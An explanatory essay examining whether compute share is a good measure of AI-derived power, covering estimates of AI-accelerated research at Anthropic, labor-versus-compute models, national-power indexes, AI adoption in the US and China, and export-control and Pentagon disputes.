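Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

METR tried to measure how much this has sped up Anthropic's progress. Its staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5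 to 2.8.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Many of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from properly checking either judgment.

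Tadepalli replies that METR's 80 percent leaves out research compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and their employer has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute for experiments. Software progress then speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55 percent of this gain and experiments for 45 percent. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for research compute, and other causes make up the rest.

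Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its accounts. Anthropic may have been unable to get chips that fast, or unwilling to divert them from paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Barlark also quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". That is one person's impression, but it matches what Tadepalli's formula would predict.

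Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more productive AI must have made Anthropic's researchers if it doubled the speed of the company's overall progress. Growth in training compute also contributes to progress, so software progress alone must have become two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter about equally, labor must have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because discoveries also get harder, Cotra's best guess is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, although Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, had considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely with an earlier model.

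A tenfold gain of this kind is like having every researcher work ten times as fast, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring, no matter how many people it added. Extra chips mostly let a developer run more copies of a model, which is similar to hiring more people. A competitor with plenty of compute but weaker models might therefore get only a small part of Anthropic's gain.

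Compute matters a lot under both explanations, because AI systems that do research need chips just as their experiments do. If research compute caused much of the acceleration, other developers with many chips could get a similar benefit, but if AI caused most of it, they would first need models as good as Anthropic's.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Tadepalli's formula assumes a particular relationship between labor and compute. Whitfill and Wu use a more general one:

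F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is now research compute, L is research labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor can replace compute. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort no matter how much labor is added. When σ is exactly 1, the formula has the same form as Tadepalli's.

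Suppose labor and compute start equal and have equal weight, and then labor increases tenfold while compute stays the same. Research effort becomes 4.6 times as large if σ is 2.58 and 3.2 times as large if σ is 1. It doesn't change if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu studied 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought so much more of it that pay fell as a share of their research costs. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that labor can replace compute quite easily.

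But an experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces raw research compute with the number of experiments a developer can run near the scale of its largest models:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x is above 1 if researchers can learn from smaller experiments. For example, x is 1,000 if they can predict a large model's behavior from runs a thousandth of its size. Models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. In this version, σ is about zero, so additional researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

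Neither estimate is reliable. Allowing for the size of training runs changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the first estimate were right. The second relies on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, a ratio that Whitfill and Wu applied to every company and year. Denain and Wu's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its R&D compute as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio throughout wouldn't affect σ, but σ could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

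The two versions imply very different things for Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. If labor can replace compute, such companies could partly make up for this by hiring more researchers, who are available in China. If it can't, they need more chips, or researchers who can learn more from small experiments. Sanderson and colleagues' finding that techniques for large models can make small ones worse suggests that learning more from small experiments is difficult.

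However, the second version does not always favor the developer with more compute. E depends on how a developer divides its compute rather than on how much it has. If a developer has ten times its rival's compute but also trains models ten times as large, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than the rival. It gets a better model from the larger training run, but its research is no faster.

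The value of σ also affects whether AI could cause a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI researchers improve their own algorithms ever faster without new chips. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible if σ is below 1, because the researchers would be limited by how many experiments they could run. If σ is above 1, it could happen as long as new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. A developer that started such an explosion a few months early could pull far ahead of a rival with more chips, and compute share would then be a poor guide to who had the most power.

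### Better workers against more workers

Having nine times as many AI workers is less of an advantage if the other side's workers are better. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

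Under the square-root rule, a developer would need about 3.2 times as many copies of the older model to speed up research as much as the newer one does. Nine times as many would more than make up for the difference. But this estimate is based on a single task that people and AI did together, so it is a rough guide to what AI workers could do alone.

Running more copies of a model helps most when each copy has a reasonable chance of success and someone can recognize a correct answer. In nine independent tries, a model that solves a problem one time in four has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once, while a model that succeeds one time in a thousand has less than a 1 percent chance. Many slightly weaker models may be nearly useless on a problem that only the best model can solve.

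Models also differ in how much compute they need, which is c in the formula for the number of AI workers. If Chinese models did the same work with a third of the compute, an American advantage of nine to one in compute would become an advantage of only three to one in workers.

### Pooled compute

Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the US couldn't. Suppose the US has 9 units of compute and five frontier developers divide half of it equally, so each gets 0.9 units. If each puts half of that into research, it has 0.45 units of research compute. China has only 1 unit, but a national project that pooled all of it and put half into research would have 0.5 units, slightly more than any one American developer.

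The American developers would still do more research overall, but much of it would be duplicated because they keep many discoveries from each other. Combining their efforts would increase their speed by less than it increased their compute, because under the square-root rule a project with five times the compute is only 2.2 times as fast. China would also give up a lot by pooling its chips, since it would have to take them away from all their other uses.

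Pooling would matter most if the US paused its research. In Gan's scenario, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Gan also finds that a pause gets riskier with time, because both sides keep adding chips. After two years, a follower could catch up in less than six months, even though both sides' compute had grown at the same rate. The leader would have less time to respond, which no one could tell from the compute ratio alone.

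### Work that AI cannot speed up

More AI workers can't speed up every part of a job. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists human labor, experiments, inference and training runs as possible bottlenecks in AI research. Outside AI, a drug trial has to wait for patients to respond, and a new factory needs concrete, machines and permits.

Suppose a project includes one month of work that only people can do. AI workers do the rest, which takes nine months in one country and one month in another with nine times as many AI workers. The first country finishes in ten months and the second in two, so the second is five times as fast. If both then get ten times as many AI workers, they finish in 1.9 and 1.1 months. The second country still has nine times as many AI workers, but it is now only 1.7 times as fast.

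In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as models improve, which would make the number of AI workers matter again. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Even if AI research has no such bottleneck, a country that wants to use its AI workers to make ships, medicines or chips probably faces one.

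## What has the study of national power learned about counting resources?

Even if a country's chips could run millions of AI workers, it would be unclear how much influence those workers would bring. Political scientists have had the same difficulty in decades of counting soldiers, steel and money, because the states with the most resources have often failed to get what they wanted.

### Power over whom, and over what?

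In a classic definition from *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have done so anyway, so he has no power over them. A police officer who diverts the traffic does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight.

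Power in this sense is a relation between people, and nobody can own it the way they own a truck. Dahl's description of a power relation has four parts. The base is whatever the actor can exploit, such as a president's right to veto bills. The means is how the actor exploits it, for instance by threatening a veto. The scope is what the actor can get the other side to do, and the amount is how much more likely the other side becomes to do it:

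M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability if A does not. In Dahl's example, the Senate has a 40 percent chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television and a 10 percent chance otherwise. The president's power over the Senate, in this matter and by this means, is 0.3. M is negative when A's action makes B less likely to do the thing, as when a parent asks a child to mow the lawn and the child reliably goes swimming instead.

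Compute is part of an actor's base of power. Dahl called this base inert because someone has to use it before it affects anyone. He thought actors' bases were worth comparing only because different bases are likely to produce different responses from other people. If analysts could learn about those responses more directly, they would have little reason to compare bases.

Researchers usually can't measure one country's power over another directly, because it depends on what the second country would have done if the first had not acted. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, calls this almost impossible to observe. Counting resources is a way around that problem.

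Dahl also doubted that anyone could add up power over different matters. In his example, a professor can get ten students to sit a Friday exam when they would rather leave town, and the New Haven police can stop about half of the students who park near the professor's office from staying past the time limit. Dahl knew of no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one score, so it makes little sense to ask whether the professor or the police have more power. "AI power" may be just as hard to add up. If one country's AI is better at breaking into foreign networks and another's has more foreign customers, their ranking depends on which kind of influence one cares about.

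### Why do rich actors lose?

The United States lost in Vietnam to a much poorer enemy, and small allies often get their way with large ones. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), called this "the paradox of unrealized power". The usual explanation was that the stronger side lacked skill or will. Baldwin thought it more useful to say that its resources were suited to a different kind of contest, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker.

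Economists call money fungible because the same dollars can pay a druggist, a farmer or a bank. Baldwin argued that no political resource comes close to money in this respect. Nuclear weapons, for example, can deter a nuclear attack, but they did not help the United States rescue the *Pueblo*, a Navy ship that North Korea seized in 1968. They can even be a handicap to a country that wants one of its citizens elected UN secretary-general.

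Baldwin disliked explanations that blame failure on a lack of skill or will, partly because they can excuse any wrong forecast. An analyst who measured national power by something irrelevant could still blame every defeat on weak leadership. Someone who relies on compute share could make the same excuse when the actor with the most chips fails to get its way. Baldwin wanted analysts to include the chance of successful use in their estimates from the start, and to assume that a resource works only in particular situations until they find evidence that it works more widely.

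Compute looks unusually fungible by this standard, since the same chips can be used to write software, design drugs or choose advertisements. This gives the owner flexibility in what to produce, but whether the product changes anyone else's behavior depends on what they want and what else they can get.

Baldwin defines a country's dependence on imported oil as what it would have to give up to go without the oil, regardless of the price it pays. By the same reasoning, a company with a vast number of chips has little power over a customer who can easily rent similar ones elsewhere. A large share of the world's compute gives its owner this kind of power only to the extent that it leaves customers with few alternatives.

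### The closest precedent for compute share

The Composite Index of National Capability is the most widely used measure of countries' material resources. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced it in 1972 as part of the Correlates of War Project, which collects data on the history of war. The index has six components: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. The latest edition, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers every year from 1816 to 2022.

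To calculate a country's score, researchers divide its figure for each of the six components by the world total. A country with 300,000 of the world's 20 million soldiers, for example, has a share of 0.015. Researchers then average the six shares, giving each equal weight. The table shows the result for two invented countries.

| Share of world total | Poor, populous country | Rich, smaller country |
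|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 3% |
| Urban population | 14% | 5% |
| Military personnel | 14% | 4% |
| Military spending | 4% | 20% |
| Energy consumption | 4% | 14% |
| Iron and steel production | 4% | 14% |
| **Average** | **10%** | **10%** |

Both countries score 0.10, although they would fight very different wars and want different things from a negotiation. The equal weights are a convention, and if population counted half as much, the rich country would score higher.

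Compute share is calculated like the index, but with one component instead of six, which avoids the problem of weights but leaves out everything else a country has. The index assumes that equal values of an indicator contribute equally to capability, a premise that the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) calls "sometimes questionable." Analysts make a similar assumption about compute when they treat an H100 equivalent in a frontier lab like one in a half-finished data center.

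The index's makers wanted to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of material strength. They never claimed that it measured power, and they did not choose the components to predict success in diplomacy or war. They warned of mounting evidence that material strength and success "differ in important ways". They also made two omissions that Dahl and Baldwin would have thought serious. They left out geography, because its effect depends on which two countries one compares, and political institutions, because these affect how efficiently a country uses its resources.

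Many users have ignored the warning. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Kitchen (2026) argues that scholars built such indexes to explain broad historical patterns and that analysts then misused them to predict whether a state could impose its will. Kitchen calls confusing power with the resources that may produce it the "vehicle fallacy". Whiskey, for example, can make someone drunk only if they drink it, and how drunk they get depends on the drinker.

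A single error or change of method can also have a large effect on the data. The 3.0 edition credited Russia with 15.2 million military personnel in 2000, when the correct figure was about 1 million. Correcting the error lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Nigeria's GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year) rose 89 percent overnight in 2014 because statisticians updated their method. Kitchen points out that no serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful.

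### Subtracting the costs

The index has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s, largely because China has so many people and makes so much steel. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that such rankings are flawed because most measures of power are gross, meaning they add up a country's resources without deducting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's book on American power, explains that gross measures therefore overrate poor, populous countries, whose welfare and security burdens use up much of what they produce.

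No government publishes accounts that would allow a direct subtraction, so Beckley used a rough substitute:

net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per capita

GDP reflects the size of the economy. GDP per capita, or output per person, is a proxy for efficiency, on the reasoning that a country producing little per person has little left after meeting basic needs.

Beckley's clearest example is China and Britain in the nineteenth century. China had a much larger economy and, on paper, about 800,000 soldiers, but most of them were scattered across the empire keeping order. Britain defeated it in the First Opium War (1839–42) and, with France, in the Second (1856–60). The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that China's economy was still 1.9 times the size of Britain's in 1870, but that Britain's output per person was six times China's. On Beckley's measure, Britain was therefore ahead by about 3.2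 to one (6 / 1.9).

The example fits less well at the start of the period. In Maddison's figures for 1820, China is ahead by about two to one even on the net measure, so the ranking changed sometime in the next fifty years, possibly after the first war had begun.

Beckley also tested the measure statistically on great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years. Net resources predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross measures. Beckley then substituted the net measure into recent studies from leading journals, which improved the statistical fit of most of them. Beckley had found similar evidence in an earlier study of hundreds of battles from 1898 to 1987, in which soldiers from more developed economies regularly fought better than an equal number from poorer ones.

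This is better evidence than anyone has for compute share, because Beckley checked a measure of resources against a long record of who prevailed. But the net measure can still be wrong about a particular dispute even though it does better than gross measures, and critics have found problems with it.

Reardon (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*, welcomed the move from gross to net measures but noted that the data for a full accounting of costs do not exist. GDP per capita therefore serves as a proxy for those costs within a measure that is itself a proxy for power.

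A post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, responding to Beckley's earlier work, objected that low incomes can also make military forces cheaper to build and field. It noted that China's middle class, about 250 million people, was already not much smaller than the whole US population of 307 million, and argued that the poverty of another 750 million Chinese probably did little to reduce the country's military capability.

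Multiplying GDP by GDP per capita is the same as squaring GDP and dividing by population. The formula therefore makes the strong assumption that anyone who produces less than half the national average reduces a country's power. Suppose a country has 250 million people who each produce $20,000 a year. Its GDP is $5 trillion, and its score is 5 × 20 = 100. Add 750 million people who each produce $2,000, and GDP rises to $6.5 trillion while output per person falls to $6,500. The score drops to 6.5 × 6.5, or about 42, although nobody in the first group has become poorer. That may be right if the government has to spend heavily on the added people, but the formula applies the same penalty whether or not the government does.

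A different objection is that a country may not need to match the leader to compete with it. Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, examined an agreed list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990 and found that many had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP. The Soviet Union never exceeded about 44 percent of American GDP, yet it sustained a rivalry with the United States for decades. Because the two countries had similar populations, 44 percent of GDP was only about 19 percent on Beckley's measure (0.44² = 0.19).

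Lind concludes that debates about whether China will catch up with the United States use the wrong benchmark, because China already has more resources than a typical great power of the past. A great power also needs more than one kind of resource. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but seem unlikely to build the militaries, while India and Russia are close to the economic thresholds but well below the military spending threshold.

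A measure can therefore rank two countries correctly and still mislead people about whether the weaker one can cause serious trouble. Counts by location and by memory bandwidth put China's compute at between an eleventh and a sixth of America's. Many great powers had a larger fraction of the leading country's GDP than that. But nobody knows how much compute a country needs to compete, and the amount can't be inferred from the threshold for GDP.

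### Turning resources into results

Beckley's measure allows for efficiency with a single number. In 2000, the think tank RAND tried to describe it in detail. Tellis and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, wanted to help American intelligence agencies recognize countries that might become rivals of equal strength. They thought that visible military indicators gave an incomplete and perhaps misleading picture, and proposed looking at three levels:

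- National resources include technology, business enterprise, skilled people, capital and raw materials.
- National performance is the ability to convert those resources into something useful. It covers the pressures a country faces from abroad, the state's capacity to set goals and mobilize society, and the ideas that guide how people solve problems.
- Military capability includes budgets, troops and weapons, along with the strategy, training and innovation that make them effective in combat.

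Compute belongs to the first level. The second covers much of what determines how widely a country uses a new technology, and Jeffrey Ding considers such widespread use central to the rise of great powers. A country could do well on one level and badly on the next, and the framework lets an analyst see where. But it requires dozens of judgments and gives no obvious way to combine them.

Attempts to force such judgments into one number have gone badly. Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, published this formula in 1975:

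perceived power = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

C stands for population and territory, E for economic capability, M for military capability, S for strategic purpose and W for national will. Cline gave the United States 35 points and the Soviet Union 67.5. Much of the difference came from strategic purpose, where the Soviet Union got 0.8 and the United States 0.3. If both countries had had identical resources and scored 0.5 for will, that gap alone would have put the Soviet Union more than 60 percent ahead. Baldwin complained that Cline gave high marks for clear plans of "international aggrandizement" and mostly ignored what each country was trying to get others to do.

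Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, studied conversion at the level of individual battles. According to the Dupuy Institute (2016), Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) sorted theories of victory by whether they credited greater numbers, better technology, or force employment, meaning how armies use what they have. Biddle found the evidence behind the existing theories weak and argued that force employment mattered most.

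Biddle argues that since the First World War, armies have needed particular skills to survive modern firepower. Attackers must use cover, spread out, and coordinate infantry with artillery and tanks. Defenders must arrange their forces in depth and keep reserves. In March 1918, German troops had only a modest advantage in numbers, but they had mastered these methods and broke through British lines that were packed too far forward. In July 1944, during Operation Goodwood in Normandy, the British attacked with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but failed to break through a deep defense.

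Biddle's argument resembles the case for algorithmic efficiency, because in both, a method can multiply the value of equipment. But good methods are apparently harder for armies to copy than for AI developers. Many armies still can't carry out military principles that have been public for a century, because doing so requires years of training and trust in junior officers. Biddle's findings about battles also don't apply directly to national power, since a country can win most of its battles and still lose the war.

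### The case for counting anyway

Even if results are what matter, analysts cannot rely on them alone to judge countries' power, because wars between great powers are rare. An analyst could wait decades for evidence about a particular pair of countries. The evidence would also come too late, because a government wants to know whether a rival could win a war before the war starts, and it may need ten years to build the ships or train the engineers to respond.

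Outcomes can also be misleading. Kitchen warns against an "exercise fallacy", in which people confuse power with its successful use. North Vietnam got what it wanted, but few people would say it was more powerful than the United States in the 1960s. It cared more about the result and was willing to bear far greater losses. An analyst who counted that victory as proof of superior power would badly misjudge a conflict in which the United States cared just as much.

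*In Defense of Bean Counting* (2023), from West Point's Modern War Institute, makes a more limited argument. Resource counts predict combat poorly, it concedes, because combat depends on many things, including luck. But it argues that they are still an important guide to national power, and that they can inform judgments about the battlefield if analysts also consider the situation. In Ukraine, both sides fought with ingenuity, but they also needed ammunition, equipment and soldiers, and their supplies rose and fell.

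The case for counting resources is strongest in long contests that both sides badly want to win. A clever tactic may decide one battle, but the other side can learn from it, whereas an army without shells can't fire back. Compute share should likewise be more informative about a decade of competition between two determined countries than about a single negotiation or cyberattack. It can also be estimated early, because data centers take time to build and outsiders can often see them going up.

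### What carries over to compute

Beckley's main lesson is to subtract resources already committed to other uses. For compute, that means subtracting the chips already committed to other work. This can narrow a gap, as it probably does between OpenAI and Anthropic when compute used for inference is excluded, or widen one, as in Parrack's comparison of the United States and China.

Which compute to subtract from the total depends on the contest. Compute that serves customers is subtracted in a race to build the next model, but in a competition for customers it is the main resource, and research compute is subtracted instead. An analyst therefore has to say what is in dispute before subtracting anything, which is also Dahl's and Baldwin's point.

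"The United States has more AI power than China" is too vague to check. A better claim would name the actors, the issue and the means. For example, one could claim that a threat to cut off rented chips would raise the chance of a particular government adopting American AI rules from 20 to 50 percent. In Dahl's terms, that would be a power of 0.3. The numbers would be guesses, but estimating them would draw attention to factors that a compute share leaves out, such as whether the government could rent chips elsewhere and how much it dislikes the rules.

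The hardest lesson to follow is to test the measure against outcomes. Beckley had two centuries of wars and disputes to test against, while large-scale AI has existed for only a few years and has not yet decided a war between major powers. Smaller contests are more common, so researchers could record companies' compute shares now and check later which companies won large contracts, raised prices without losing customers, or got their terms in negotiations. For countries, they could look at which governments changed their policies after gaining or losing access to chips.

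Such tests would need to compare compute share with a forecast from GDP and military spending alone, because countries with a lot of compute also tend to be rich and well armed. Compute share might predict which countries get their way simply because it tracks GDP. It would be worth using only if it improved on that forecast, and no one has yet shown that it does.

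## How do adoption and existing institutions turn AI capability into power?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise far more by spreading an important new technology through their economies than by inventing it. If he is right, a country with a small share of the world's compute could gain a lot of power from AI by using it better in its factories, hospitals and offices than any other country does.

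### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have so many uses that they eventually change most industries. Ding thinks countries gain most from these technologies late, once many industries use them, and criticizes the theory that a country gets ahead by dominating a few new industries early and collecting the profits before others catch up. Companies need decades to reorganize their work around a general-purpose technology. The country that does this fastest tends to have many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a particular mine or mill. Ding calls the schools and training that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure".

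The evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists and engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair machines, and machinery spread through more of its industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain, partly by using machine tools to make interchangeable parts for products from sewing machines to cars. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never caught up. Three cases are a small basis for a general theory, and the winners had other advantages, such as America's huge domestic market.

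AI may spread faster than earlier technologies did. In 1899, 17 years after Edison opened a power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Unlike those motors, a chatbot needs no new wiring. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Microsoft's claim that no general-purpose technology has spread so quickly.

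AI might also reward the leader more than electricity did, because AI already helps with AI research, whereas a generator couldn't help engineers invent a better one. A country a few months ahead might therefore extend its lead before slower adopters catch up. JPMorganChase describes the United States and China as making opposite bets, the United States on frontier capability and China on adoption and on building AI into physical systems.

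So far, AI use has spread much faster than its effects on firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Ding's theory predicts something like this at an early stage, but the survey results would be the same if AI were less useful to most companies than its developers hope.

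### Does the United States or China use AI more?

Even within the United States, estimates of adoption vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. In a separate survey of individuals, about 41 percent used generative AI for work. The Census Bureau's figure stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Large firms use AI more, so Yotzov and colleagues' much higher figure may partly reflect a sample with fewer small firms.

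The number of firms using AI barely changed during those months, even though the world's capacity to run AI agents was growing more than fourfold a year. Existing users and AI developers probably used much of the new capacity.

Surveys that cover both countries disagree about which is ahead. CSIS compared three of them:

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
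| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI at least partly for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The United States has 6 to 11 times China's compute, depending on the count, but its adoption rate is not much more than 1.7 times China's in any of these surveys. A compute ratio is therefore a poor measure of how widely people use AI.

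Compute may be a better guide than the number of users to how much work AI does, because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a programmer who runs 50 coding agents each count as one user. Because China has more people, Microsoft's adoption rates imply about 150 million users there and 58 million in the United States. If the United States has seven times as much compute as China, it has about 18 times as much per user. That ratio overstates the difference in use, because chips in the United States also serve foreigners, train models and choose advertisements.

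Even the share of people in China who use generative AI is uncertain. S&P Global (2026) found that 89 percent of the online adults it surveyed there used it, nearly six times the rate Microsoft reported. The two studies covered different groups at different times, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

Chinese companies also have trouble turning AI into profit. Zhang's *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive* (2026) reports an Accenture study in which 88 percent of the firms that had run AI pilots had moved beyond them, up from 46 percent a year earlier, but very few had seen a large improvement in their finances. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports a later survey of 205 executives in which almost half of the companies said returns were below expectations.

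The countries differ more clearly in where they apply AI. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarizes and partly reprints a comparison of American and Chinese AI developers that RAND published in August 2026. Only about a fifth of the firms in each country develop foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on. American firms are more concentrated in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese firms in robotics, autonomous driving, manufacturing, transportation and energy. RAND studied firms that make AI products, so its data cover what those firms are trying to sell, not how many customers use it.

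China has many more places to use AI in manufacturing than the United States. It had about 2 million factory robots in 2024, five times as many, though many factory robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI. But CSIS notes that Chinese companies use relatively little cloud computing, which makes it harder to install and update AI across the economy. Ding also thinks China is worse at spreading technology than people usually assume, according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview. None of these sources establishes that either country leads in adoption overall.

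### American chips, Chinese models

When people do adopt AI, the influence may go to someone other than the owner of the chips. The Fortune article *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) describes how American infrastructure helps Chinese developers win customers around the world. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in data centers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than half of the cloud market. China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign customers. Yet at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

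A count by owner credits those chips to the United States, and their owners earn money from them. But Bresnick argues that the arrangement also brings revenue to Chinese developers and soft power to China, whose government wants to be the leading supplier of advanced AI, especially to poorer countries. American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb, for example, relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

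It's hard to tell how much power China gets when foreign companies use its open-weight models. A Chinese developer decides how its model answers questions about Taiwan, and a company that builds products around the model may adopt its successors. But once the developer has published the weights, it can't switch off copies in other companies' data centers, and customers can retrain or replace the model. The US government could also try to stop American data centers from offering the model.

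Phillips-Robins and colleagues predict that the countries hosting data centers will shape who controls AI, what values it contains and how people use it. The Chinese models on American chips are a counterexample, at least for values. The argument is stronger where customers depend on models they can't run themselves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list South Korea among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips. S&P Global found that ChatGPT and Gemini were the most popular AI tools there, even though domestic ones exist. South Korea could get all the economic benefits Ding describes and still be vulnerable if OpenAI or Google withdrew its service.

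### When legal authority outranks compute

Governments can decide who may use chips that they don't own. American export controls barred Chinese companies from importing some Nvidia chips, but the companies could still rent those chips in data centers outside China. The US Commerce Department closed this loophole with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

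The rule could change how much compute each country can use even if no chips move. If Chinese companies lost all the chips they rent abroad, the American advantage in compute, counted by user, would rise from Pilz and Khan's figure of 8.1 to 1 to about 11 to 1. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips rented abroad. However, Bresnick points out that Chinese models will still be able to spread on American infrastructure, because the rule governs which chips Chinese companies can use.

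A government can also act against a leading developer at home, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from defense contracts.

The government had made two designations under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found one unconstitutional, as retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals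 court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). As of mid-November, the September ruling still stood.

Neither Anthropic's compute nor the quality of its models prevented the designation. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic more easily because it had alternatives, including Google, with which it reached an agreement in April.

Still, while the Pentagon can refuse to buy from Anthropic, the designation doesn't by itself give it the unrestricted version of Claude it wanted. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On that reasoning, a developer has some power over anyone who relies on its model, even if the customer owns the chips.

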